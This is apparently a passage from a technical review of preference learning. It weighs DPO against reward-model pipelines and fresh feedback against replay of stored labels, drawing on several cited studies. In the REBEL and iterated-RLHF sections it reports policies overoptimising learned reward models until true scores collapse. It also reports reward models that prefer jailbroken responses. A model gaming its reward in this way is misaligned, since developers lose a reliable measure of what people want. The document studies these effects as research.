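Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that such an advantage exists in a case where the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n records, the estimation error of DPO is at least of order d/n, whereas a reward model restricted to k features can achieve about k·log(d)/n. For 1,000 features of which 10 matter, and 10,000 records, these figures are 0.1 and 0.007, ignoring constants. Both methods use the same records, so the improvement comes from assuming that few features matter to the reward, a property that the DPO policy's parameters obscure.

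The advantage can also go the other way. Shi and colleagues show that with unlimited data, the two-stage route does at least as well as DPO if the reward network can represent the true reward but the policy network can't represent the best policy. If the reward network is instead the one that falls short, DPO does at least as well as the two-stage route. So it matters which network is better suited to the task, and that may not be the reward network.

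To test their explanation, Swamy and colleagues looked for tasks where scoring should be no easier than writing. In one, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which leave little to plan. Online DPO raised the DPO policy's win rate by about 1 point at most. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. Anyone who could compute that reward would already know the reference and could copy it. Online DPO did not improve the policy on this task, while a second epoch of offline DPO improved it slightly.

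Both results fit the hypothesis and are the best evidence for it, but other explanations also fit. Twenty-five two-word summaries of one post, sampled at a temperature of 0.1, are probably close to identical, so the best and worst would differ little. With ROUGE-L, a reward model has no access to the reference summary for a new post, so its rankings may have been too inaccurate for the policy to learn anything from them.

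Swamy and colleagues also found that reward models much smaller than the policy chose among its summaries about as well as reward models of the same size, and that much larger ones were no better. This would be expected if summaries were simple to score, but it gives little evidence about how hard they are to write. The hypothesis also predicts that the online advantage will vanish with enough records, but the advantage stayed roughly constant up to the full pool. Swamy and colleagues argue that the pool is probably still far too small, which may be true but leaves the prediction untested.

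### Learning to check without learning to write

The most direct challenge comes from Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They agree that implicit reward models, the kind DPO trains, often predict preferences less well than explicit ones, but they deny that this happens because an implicit reward model must also learn to generate responses.

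Suppose a model has to score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one. Its implicit reward is β · log(π/π₀), so it only has to raise the probability of correct responses relative to their starting probability. Razin and colleagues prove that it can achieve this margin without multiplying the total probability of correct responses by more than exp(δ/β), which is about 22,000 when δ is 1 and β is 0.1. A model that started with a one in 10¹⁵ chance of writing a correct answer could therefore score every correct answer above every incorrect one and still have only about a two in 100 billion chance of writing a correct one.

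An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles confirmed this. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained as an implicit reward model distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. The implicit reward model produced no valid cycles when asked to generate them, even for graphs it had trained on.

Razin and colleagues blame the way implicit reward models handle words. Let z(y) be the network's internal representation of a response and its prompt. If training adjusts only the final scoring layer, one step on a record changes an explicit model's reward for some other response y by an amount proportional to

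z(y) · (z(y⁺) − z(y⁻)).

A response that means much the same as the preferred one usually has a similar representation, so its reward also rises. An implicit reward also depends on which tokens the two responses share. Making "yes" more likely as the next word makes "sure" less likely, even when both would express the same preference.

In one experiment, explicit and implicit reward models both learned perfectly to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. With a realistic preference pool and six models of up to 8 billion parameters, explicit reward models again did better on paraphrased and translated responses, but implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

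This is a serious problem for the simplest version of Swamy and colleagues' explanation, but it doesn't rule that explanation out. Their claim is about how many records learning takes, and a proof that a good implicit checker exists doesn't show that DPO can find it from 92,900 noisy records. The two-word summaries also raise a problem for Razin and colleagues' explanation. They prove that in a simplified setting with one-token responses, an implicit reward model is never more than 50% accurate on tokens it hasn't seen. If dependence on tokens were the main cause, one might expect it to matter in two-word summaries too, unless the test summaries mostly used words from the training pairs. Both effects could well occur in ordinary summaries.

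### Where fresh samples help most

A year before this debate, Tajwar and colleagues had asked when on-policy sampling helps, given that the reward model comes from the same records that offline methods use. They found that fresh samples make little difference if the starting policy already produces good responses often. They help when it rarely does, because training then has to move probability a long way, and new samples show what the policy currently produces.

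Their simplest experiment gives the algorithm the true reward function instead of a reward model, so sampling can't reveal anything about the objective. Each response is a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. For a fixed total number of samples, drawing small batches from recent versions of the policy still produced faster learning and higher rewards than drawing large batches that became outdated during training. The difference was much smaller when the starting policy already favoured the best responses. This shows more cleanly than any language-model experiment that fresh samples can improve a policy without adding evidence about U.

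Tajwar and colleagues then tested language models, with response length as the true objective and a reward model learned from preferences. They trained with PPO on 64 responses at a time and varied the number sampled in each round from 64 to 256. When shorter was better, smaller and more frequent rounds gave shorter responses. When the target was the average length in the data, 203, the size of the rounds hardly mattered. In a third version, they truncated 95% of the responses in the preference data so that the data no longer resembled the starting policy's output, and frequent sampling helped even more. They found the same advantage on AlpacaFarm, a more realistic benchmark that used a larger reward model in place of human judges.

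They also varied the number of updates made on each sampled response. PPO did about as well with eight updates per response as with one, probably because it ignores responses that the current policy has moved too far away from. An algorithm that imitates the best of several samples did better with two updates than with one, but got worse with heavy reuse, because imitating old samples pulls the policy back towards an earlier version of itself. Performance on the ten-token task varied irregularly, with five updates beating two and ten beating seven. These results provide little evidence about the best number of epochs over preference records.

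Another finding by Tajwar and colleagues may help to explain the summarisation results. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. If the log-ratio of the preferred response drops by 3 and that of the rejected one by 5, the model has learned the preference but writes the preferred response only 5% as often as before. The lost probability goes to other responses, for which no preferences were recorded. They saw both likelihoods fall when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and more distinct pairs of responses, the preferred response became more likely.

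If offline DPO raises the probability of poor responses that appear in none of the records, the policy will start to generate them. A round of sampling will then turn them up, and the reward model can give them low scores. The records contribute to this correction through the reward model, even though training on them directly with DPO did not produce it.

### When a model's label is new evidence

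To decide whether a label adds evidence, one has to trace what went into it. Let S be the new responses together with their labels, D the pool and W₀ the starting weights. In Swamy and colleagues' main experiment, the policy and the reward model both came from D, W₀ and random numbers, and so did everything in S. Hence

I(U; S | D, W₀) = 0,

by the same reasoning that applied to the trained weights. (This ignores anything that the prompts themselves might reveal about U.) It makes no difference that the summaries are new, that there are 2.3 million of them, or that the policy improves.

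The policy itself can still gain information about U, because a reward model and a DPO policy each retain only part of what the pool contains, and not necessarily the same part. Let R be the reward model's weights and W the DPO policy's. Training on the new pairs can raise the policy's information about U to at most I(U; W, R), which may be more than I(U; W) but never exceeds I(U; D, W₀).

Now suppose the labels come from an outside judge with weights V. Then

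I(U; S | D, W₀) ≤ I(U; V | D, W₀).

The right-hand side is the information the judge holds about the objective beyond what the pool and the starting model contain. It is positive if the judge learned from other people's judgements or from other informative text, and zero if it learned only from D, starting from W₀.

Informally, the test is whether the label could have been different if people had wanted something else but the pool and the starting weights had been the same. If it could not, it is no evidence about what people want. A reward model fitted to the pool fails this test, but a judge trained on 20 other people's votes passes because those votes could have gone differently.

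Suppose those 20 votes compared the same A and B as the original ten. For someone who has already seen A win 7 of 10, another 20 votes provide about 0.7 bits of information about this gap, so the judge can provide at most that much. Asking the judge the same question 1,000 times would measure its preference very precisely but would not raise that limit. Asking about other pairs can draw out other information the judge contains.

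| Source of the labels | What went into them | Can they add evidence about U? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to the pool from the policy's starting weights | D, W₀, chance | No |
| The policy's own implicit reward | D, W₀, chance | No |
| Reward model fitted to the pool from another base model | D, another model's starting weights, chance | Yes, if that base model learned something relevant that W₀ lacks |
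| Judge trained on other human data | The judge's weights, chance | Yes, up to what the judge knows |

The third row applies to some of Swamy and colleagues' tests, in which the reward model was larger than the policy. A larger base model might have learned more about good summaries in pretraining, but they saw no discernible benefit from the larger reward models.

### Self-labelling

Swamy and colleagues also had a DPO policy write several summaries for each prompt, and kept the one with the highest implicit reward under the same policy. This raised the win rate, so the policy had evidently learned something about which summaries were good that its first attempts did not fully reflect. Selecting with a separate reward model gave noticeably better results, but that model had also learned only from the pool and the starting weights, so neither method added evidence.

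Some forms of self-labelling don't change the average update. In a method called SPIN, the developer pairs each human-written demonstration with a response from the current policy and always labels the demonstration as better. Swamy and colleagues analyse a version with a linear loss, where the policy's own responses contribute the average gradient of log π over responses drawn from π. That average is always zero because the probabilities must sum to 1, so the average update is the same as for plain imitation of the demonstrations. With other losses, the policy's responses can affect the update, but they are still labelled "worse" by a rule rather than by anyone's judgement.

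### An outside judge

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared stored and fresh responses under an outside judge in *AIPO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on 60,000 pairs based on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses from several language models. They then replaced GPT-4's labels with those of PairRM, an existing ranking model, and finally replaced the responses with the Mistral model's own. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of 805 questions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

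| Responses | Labels | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | GPT-4 | 16.5% | 20.4% | 1,664 |
| Stored | PairRM | 16.4% | 20.8% | 1,623 |
| New, from the policy | PairRM | 25.2% | 23.7% | 2,198 |

Changing the judge on the stored responses made almost no difference, whereas changing the responses raised the win rate by 8.8 points. The new responses were 35% longer, and after adjusting for length the gain was only 2.9 points. On a second benchmark of 500 harder questions, the win rate rose from 13.6% to 17.6%.

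These results can't show how much of the gain came from new evidence. Like the outside reward model in Reset Replay, PairRM could have contributed knowledge from its own training data. The more it had learned from judgements outside UltraFeedback, the more its labels could add. But better use of what the model already had would also raise the win rate, as it did for Swamy and colleagues, who used no outside judge. To separate the two effects, one could fit a reward model to the stored pool, starting from the policy's own initial weights, then use it to label the same new responses and see how much of the improvement remained.

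Shen and colleagues also divided a fixed number of training pairs among more rounds, with the latest policy writing the responses for each round. This worked better than using fewer, larger rounds, but the responses grew even longer. Shen and colleagues suggest that a policy's own responses to a prompt are often so alike that they are hard for the judge to rank. If so, later rounds may depend increasingly on the judge's small biases, and a slight bias toward longer responses will affect the labels again in every round.

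### A stored pool of model preferences

When a developer saves an outside model's labels and trains on them repeatedly, the labels are a fixed set of preferences like any other. GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback may have been new evidence when the policy first trained on them, because GPT-4 had learned from sources that the policy had not. A second epoch on the same ratings adds no evidence, just as with human labels. Rating more pairs could not have added more information than GPT-4 already contained.

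Having the same model label new pairs can reveal parts of its standard that the first set of labels did not cover, which replay can't do. But it can't reveal where that standard departs from what people want, as asking more people could. In the narrower pool that Swamy and colleagues built, GPT-4o chose the winners and also judged the final summaries. The win rate therefore measures how well the policy learned GPT-4o's preferences, and it could rise even if readers liked the summaries less.

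## What new feedback adds that replay cannot

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 comparisons of response A with response B and 1,000 of response C with response D, all for one prompt. A won 73% of its comparisons and C won 88%, so the fitted rewards put A about 1 above B and C about 2 above D. None of these comparisons provides evidence about the gap between A and C, and training on them repeatedly does not add any.

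In a reward model that keeps a separate score for each response, an update on an A–B record raises r(A) and lowers r(B) by the same amount, so their sum never changes. If A, B, C and D all start at zero, they end at 0.5, −0.5, 1 and −1, and the model gives C a 62% chance of beating A. That prediction depends on the starting scores. If A and B had both started at 5, the model would have fitted the pool equally well but ranked A far above C.

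Now ten new judges compare B with C, and seven prefer B. The B–C gap is about 0.85, with a standard error of 0.69, so A is about 1.85 above C and has an 86% chance of beating it. Even one judge's answer would have provided some evidence, though weak. The new comparisons also make the old ones more useful. Nobody has compared A with D, but combining the old and new records places A about 3.85 above D.

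Any pool forms a graph, with a point for each response and a line between each pair that someone compared. The records relate two responses' scores only if a chain of lines joins them, so a graph in k separate parts leaves k − 1 independent score gaps between parts undetermined. A ranking of nine responses forms one connected part.

Real reward models can relate A to C through features the responses share, because they don't keep a separate score for each response. But the pool can still lack evidence about some features. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a record gives evidence only about the features on which its two responses differ. If the two responses in every pair are equally long, the pool contains no evidence about length, and training leaves the weight on length unchanged.

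### What more comparisons of the same kind leave open

Some questions cannot be answered even when every response is connected and the number of judgements is unlimited. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) treats each type of feedback as a function f that turns a reward into data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that feedback can distinguish R₁ from R₂. This ambiguity is harmless if both rewards lead to the same result in the intended use.

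Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels any amount added equally to both scores. This amount is usually harmless because it doesn't affect which response is best. But it matters if a developer applies one cut-off score to all prompts, for example to decide which answers need a human check. More comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't set that cut-off.

New feedback can sometimes reveal more about the reward than replay can if it asks judges a wider range of questions. Skalse and colleagues study tasks made of many steps, in which judges compare sequences of behaviour. If the judges see only complete sequences from the beginning, the data don't fully determine how the reward is divided among the steps. Unlimited data do determine the reward of every step that can occur if judges can also compare fragments, including comparing a single step with no step at all.

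Noise in the judgements helps show how much better one response is than another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, asking about the same pair many times reveals how often each response wins, and the size of the gap between their scores can be worked out from that. Judges who never made a mistake would reveal only which response was better, so a gap of 0.1 would look the same as a gap of 10. Knowing the order is enough to choose between two known responses, but not between a style of answer that is sometimes excellent and sometimes poor and one that is always adequate. Skalse and colleagues warn that recovering the size of the gap depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise, so one should not rely on it much with real judges.

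They also prove that combining two types of feedback reduces the ambiguity if each one distinguishes some rewards that the other cannot. They add that the common types mostly share the same ambiguities.

### Judges who want different things

Disagreement among judges causes a more serious problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the judge is or which instructions they followed.

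Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Mentioning the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, helps a minority a great deal and slightly inconveniences everyone else. If 20% of users gain 10 from the information and 80% lose 1, the average effect is a gain of 1.2, but responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons. If the minority gained only 1, the average effect would be a loss of 0.6, but the comparison results would be the same. A developer cannot distinguish these two cases from anonymous comparisons, however many they collect.

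Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when comparisons depend on hidden context, no deterministic learning method always recovers the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited data. They also show that if developers choose the pairs at random, ordinary training produces a reward that ranks responses by their average chance of beating the others. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that measures how often people prefer a response but not how much they care. The two rankings agree if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, which presumably describes careless mistakes well but the grant poorly.

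The main experiment used a public pool of preference labels, half recording which response was more helpful and half which was less harmful. It tested reward models on pairs in which one response was safe and the other complied with a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to bypass a chatbot's safety training.

| Training records | Preferred the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
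| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, unmarked | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Marking each record with the question the judge had answered would have avoided the confusion, but doubling the number of unmarked records would not have.

Siththaranjan and colleagues recovered some of the missing information from the same unmarked records. They trained models to predict a range of possible scores for each response, then ranked responses by the bottom of the range. One such model preferred the jailbroken response only 13.4% of the time, with a helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%. The records had therefore contained evidence of the conflict that ordinary training averaged away. Developers can also use wide score ranges to decide where to ask who the judges are and what they were trying to assess.

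### Asking the same question again

Replaying a recorded label always gives the same answer, but a new judge of the same pair could disagree with the first. The new judge's answer is therefore evidence even when the two agree. Asking the first judge again adds more evidence than replay but less than asking a new judge, because the first judge may remember the earlier answer and will probably repeat any consistent mistake.

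*Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple model of such a judge. Each rater has a personal estimate of the true reward. One parameter sets how far these estimates tend to be from the true reward, and another sets how reliably the rater picks the response that looks better under their estimate. Unlimited answers from one rater would therefore reveal that rater's estimate exactly but still leave the true reward uncertain.

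Suppose people's views of the gap between A and B vary around the true gap with a standard deviation of 1, and A wins about 70% of the time. If m people each answer k times, the variance of the estimated gap is roughly (1 + 4.8/k)/m, where 4.8 is the variance from a single noisy choice, 1/(0.7 × 0.3).

| Who answers | New judgements | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people once each, then ten passes | 10 | 0.76 |
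| One person 100 times | 100 | 1.02 |
| Ten people ten times each | 100 | 0.38 |
| 100 people once each | 100 | 0.24 |

These figures are approximate because the two kinds of variation don't simply add on this scale. They suggest that 100 judgements from one person can be worth less than ten judgements from ten people, even if that one person's memory is wiped between questions.

Adding more judges won't correct an error that they all share. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5, but every judge overrates B by 1 because it is longer. B will win 62% of the time. After 10,000 judgements, the estimate will wrongly put B ahead by 0.5, with a standard error of 0.02. The developer would need a different kind of judgement, such as comparisons of answers cut to equal length or ratings from people who check the facts.

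### Coverage

When the judges are reliable, the next limit is which responses they see. The most demanding standard in the theory is global coverage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define it as a number C such that no policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the initial policy π₀ does:

π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≤ C for every policy π and every response y.

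Every possible response must then have a probability of at least 1/C under π₀. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a total probability below 10⁻⁶⁰, so for ordinary text C would have to be too large to be useful, above 10⁶⁰. Local coverage requires the same bound only for policies within a fixed KL divergence of π₀, so it doesn't depend on responses that a lightly trained policy would never favour.

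Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail without global coverage, whereas the two-stage method needs only local coverage. The difference arises because the two-stage method's penalty applies to the responses the policy generates. Both methods use the same preference records, so the result concerns how much each can extract from existing records. Song and colleagues leave newly collected labels to later work.

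### Why new rounds can be worth more than old ones

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, take up that question. They study on-policy DPO, in which each round has three steps:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt.
2. A judge with the true preferences picks the better one.
3. DPO trains the next policy on these new records.

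The policies have the form π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y)), where φ lists the response's features and θ their weights. The target policy has weights θ*, and the error is the distance r between θ and θ*. Coverage here means the largest factor C by which any combination of features varies more under the target policy than under the policy that wrote the responses. Comparing two responses that hardly differ in a feature reveals little about that feature's weight.

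This factor depends on the distance r between the current policy and the target. It is at most e^(2r), which is 403 when r is 3, 7.4 when r is 1 and 1 at the target. A round that brings the policy closer to the target therefore makes the next round's comparisons more informative.

If we leave out several constants, the squared error after a round of n judgements is about R² · C(r)/n, where R is the initial distance and r is the distance before the round. Suppose R = 3, C(r) is exactly e^(2r), and each round has 3,600 judgements.

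| Judgements | Total | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| One round from the initial policy, replayed any number of times | 3,600 | 1.00 |
| Three rounds' worth, all from the initial policy | 10,800 | 0.58 |
| Three rounds, each from the latest policy | 10,800 | 0.06 |

A developer would need about 1.1 million judgements to get as close as the last row using only the initial policy's responses. The example favors new rounds because it assumes the worst coverage the formula allows.

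Kim and colleagues prove that any learner restricted to comparisons of the initial policy's responses needs, in the worst case, of the order of C/ε² judgements to reduce the error to ε, where C is measured at the initial distance. This holds however the learner uses those records, including any number of passes, reweighting and relabelling. For on-policy DPO, the corresponding term is C · ln(1/ε). At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the two figures are 10,000C and 4.6C.

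That comparison exaggerates the saving. On-policy DPO also needs about R²/ε² judgements, however good its coverage becomes, because judges are noisy and greater precision takes more judgements. With R = 3 and C = 403, learning from the initial policy's responses takes about 4 million judgements and on-policy DPO takes about 90,000. The ratio is about 45, whereas the coverage terms alone would give more than 2,000. New rounds save few judgements if C is small to begin with.

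The proof makes the strong assumptions that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards, that the policies have the simple form above, and that the target is one of them. Each round must also contain at least about C judgements, so new feedback doesn't remove the initial difficulty of finding good responses. Kim and colleagues note that if the judge is wrong, the policy converges to the judge's preferences. The lower bound also describes a worst case, in which the initial policy is chosen to be unhelpful. If a different model wrote the stored responses, that model's coverage replaces C, and a varied pool could do much better than the bound suggests.

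### Well-chosen questions

Drawing some responses from a fixed distribution can also improve coverage. Kim and colleagues describe a two-round method that takes half of each round's responses from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that the developer can calculate before training. The amount of preference data this method needs does not depend on C.

The fixed distribution comes from the statistical theory of optimal design, which is used here to allocate questions so that the largest prediction variance is as small as possible. Suppose two features matter equally, and each comparison gives information about only one of them. If 9,900 records concern the first feature and 100 concern the second, the estimated weight on the second has 99 times the variance of the estimated weight on the first. Splitting the 10,000 questions evenly would reduce the larger variance to 1/50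 of its value and make the two variances equal.

The method then needs about dR²/ε² judgements for d features, under a somewhat different measure of error. The fixed half gives the first-round policy good coverage, and the second round uses it. A developer could store the fixed half's prompts and responses long before training, so the advantage of that half comes from what the judges compare and doesn't depend on how recent the material is. But the calculation can't be applied directly to a language model, because it requires solving a small optimisation problem for every prompt over all its possible responses. A developer could approximate it by choosing from a limited set of candidates.

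### New rounds against more passes

The idea that feedback should continue during training dates from early work combining human preferences with deep reinforcement learning. Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). In one variant, they trained the reward model only on queries from the beginning of training, and they took the resulting behaviour as a sign that feedback generally has to continue during reinforcement learning.

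Kim and colleagues ran a more direct test of replay, on summarising forum posts. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote two summaries of each post, and an existing 6.9-billion-parameter reward model picked the winner. One arm repeated this for five rounds, using the latest policy to write the summaries each time. The other made five passes over the first round's records. Both arms should have made about the same number of updates, so this is close to the comparison that the experiments on repeated passes lacked. On average over five runs, the policies trained on new rounds improved quickly, while those trained on replayed records levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

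Replay did better on general chat. The test started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used ArmoRM, the reward model from the Reset Replay experiments, as the judge. The length-adjusted win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31.97% |
| One new round | 39.83% |
| Two new rounds | 43.16% |
| Three new rounds | 45.44% |
| Three passes over stored records | 41.26% |

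If one new round and one pass over the stored records are equivalent, the two extra passes added 1.4 points to the win rate and the two extra rounds added 5.6. With 805 questions, each win rate has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points, so the gain from replay could be noise. The policy trained for three passes scored slightly higher on some tests of general ability, including a test of truthfulness, where it scored 57.2% compared with 55.5% after three new rounds.

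A fixed model judged the responses in both experiments. With human judges, the advantage of new feedback might be larger, because new judges would also bring new opinions, or smaller, because people's judgments are noisier.

New responses don't prevent overoptimisation by themselves. Kim and colleagues also tested REBEL, a method that fits the policy to differences in reward. REBEL measures drift in each round from the previous round's policy, so changes can compound. If every round doubles the odds of one response over another, five rounds multiply them by 32, and the policy eventually produces only the favoured response. REBEL's win rate rose to 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, although every round had new responses and new scores. A version that corrected for the compounding was still improving in the fifth round.

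### Keeping the old records

In on-policy DPO as Kim and colleagues define it, each update uses only the newest records. Their theory suggests that leaving out the older records loses almost no precision. In the three-round example above, the first round supplies less than 1% as much precision as the third.

Experiments on the two-stage pipeline suggest the opposite. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting preferences, fitting a reward model and training a policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the fitted reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, and they trained every reward model for five passes over its data.

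They compared three ways of using the records from earlier rounds:

- Training each reward model on the newest records only.
- Training it on a sample from all rounds, of the same size as one round.
- Training it on everything collected so far.

Keeping all the records worked best, especially when the policy had moved 50 to 200 nats from its starting point. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the newest records alone, so much of the benefit came from having more records. With data from four rounds, the best reward models could learn from comparisons on up to 4,000 instructions.

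Training on only the newest records still gave better results than training on only the first round's. Both sets were the same size, and in this comparison the policy restarted from the same point each time, so the improvement must come largely from which responses the judge saw. Past about 200 nats, the policy trained on the first round's reward model collapsed to negative true scores, while the policies trained on later rounds' reward models all stayed positive.

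The restarts may also explain why old records mattered more here than in the theory. A policy that restarts from the beginning again produces responses like those in the early records, so the reward model has to score those correctly too. Discarding any records is also harmful when a round has only 1,000 instructions.

Wolf and colleagues tried to save computation by keeping the earlier reward models instead of the records, and averaging either their scores or their weights. With smaller reward models, neither method did much better than using the latest model alone. By the fourth round, averaging the scores of larger models worked almost as well as keeping all the records. A reward model captures only part of the information in its data, and a smaller one presumably captures less.

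The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every design. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimised in the second round and new labels did not correct it. Its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice.

Old preferences can help even when the new feedback takes another form. Agnihotri and colleagues use a stored pool of comparisons to set a learner's starting belief, and the learner then receives numerical scores. In their analysis, a response remains a candidate for the best if it has won at least one comparison or has never appeared in the pool. The old records rule out the rest, so the learner can use its new feedback on the remaining candidates. How much to trust the pool depends on the raters' competence, which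 their method models.

### Choosing the next question

A developer who can afford a few more judgements has to decide which ones to buy. Choosing by expected information gain, the measure used earlier to value one more label, requires a model of what the judge might answer. A simpler rule depends only on which comparisons are already in the pool.

*Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) applies such a rule to a single user with few records. Its algorithm first adds records from other users whose estimated preferences look similar. A looser definition of "similar" brings in more records, but also more people with different preferences. The algorithm then finds the combination of features on which the records are least informative and gives the user two responses to compare that differ mainly in that combination.

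Suppose there are ten features and each record bears on one of them. Nine features have 1,000 records each and the last has ten. A hundred random questions would bring the last feature to about 20 records, while a hundred questions chosen to target it would bring it to 110. Reaching 110 with random questions would take about 1,000 of them. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When a few poorly covered directions limit the result, one chosen question can be worth up to d ordinary records, where d is the number of features.

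The algorithm's tests were simulations on artificial data and a public set of summaries. It started with 20% of the stored records and then collected answers to 500 questions. It outperformed the same algorithm with random questions by 57.5%, and an existing method that chose its questions well but had no stored records by 87.6%. The second figure is another sign that old records help, although the existing method also lacked the other users' data. Because the users were simulated and their preferences had a known form, the gains would probably be smaller with real users.

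The least-covered direction isn't always worth exploring, because it may concern responses that no sensible policy would produce. Collecting preferences on those responses would improve the reward model without improving the policy. Drawing the candidate pairs from the current policy is a simple way to reduce this risk.

### When replay is the better use of money

Another pass takes computation, while new judgements cost money and often take weeks to collect. To help decide which is needed, the developer can set aside some prompts from the existing records, then train one reward model on half of the remaining records and another on all of them, stopping each when its held-out loss stops falling. If the full pool gives a clearly lower loss than half of it, more records of the same kind would probably lower it further. If the model trained on the full pool was still improving when its first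 pass ended, a second pass is the obvious first step.

This test can't detect poor coverage, because the held-out records come from the same source as the rest. To detect it, the developer needs a small number of new judgements on the current policy's responses. With 400 judgements, the accuracy estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If a reward model is right on 70% of held-out records but only 55% of the new ones, it predicts preferences poorly on the responses the policy now produces, and further passes over the old records are unlikely to fix that. If the two figures are close, replay or a better-tuned penalty is worth trying before collecting many new labels.

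Replay is also the better choice when the only new labels available would have the same known fault as the old ones. If the original raters favoured long answers, another 10,000 labels from the same people under the same instructions would mostly repeat that bias. It would make more sense to keep training on the existing labels, with a correction for length, and save the money for raters who can check whether the answers are right.
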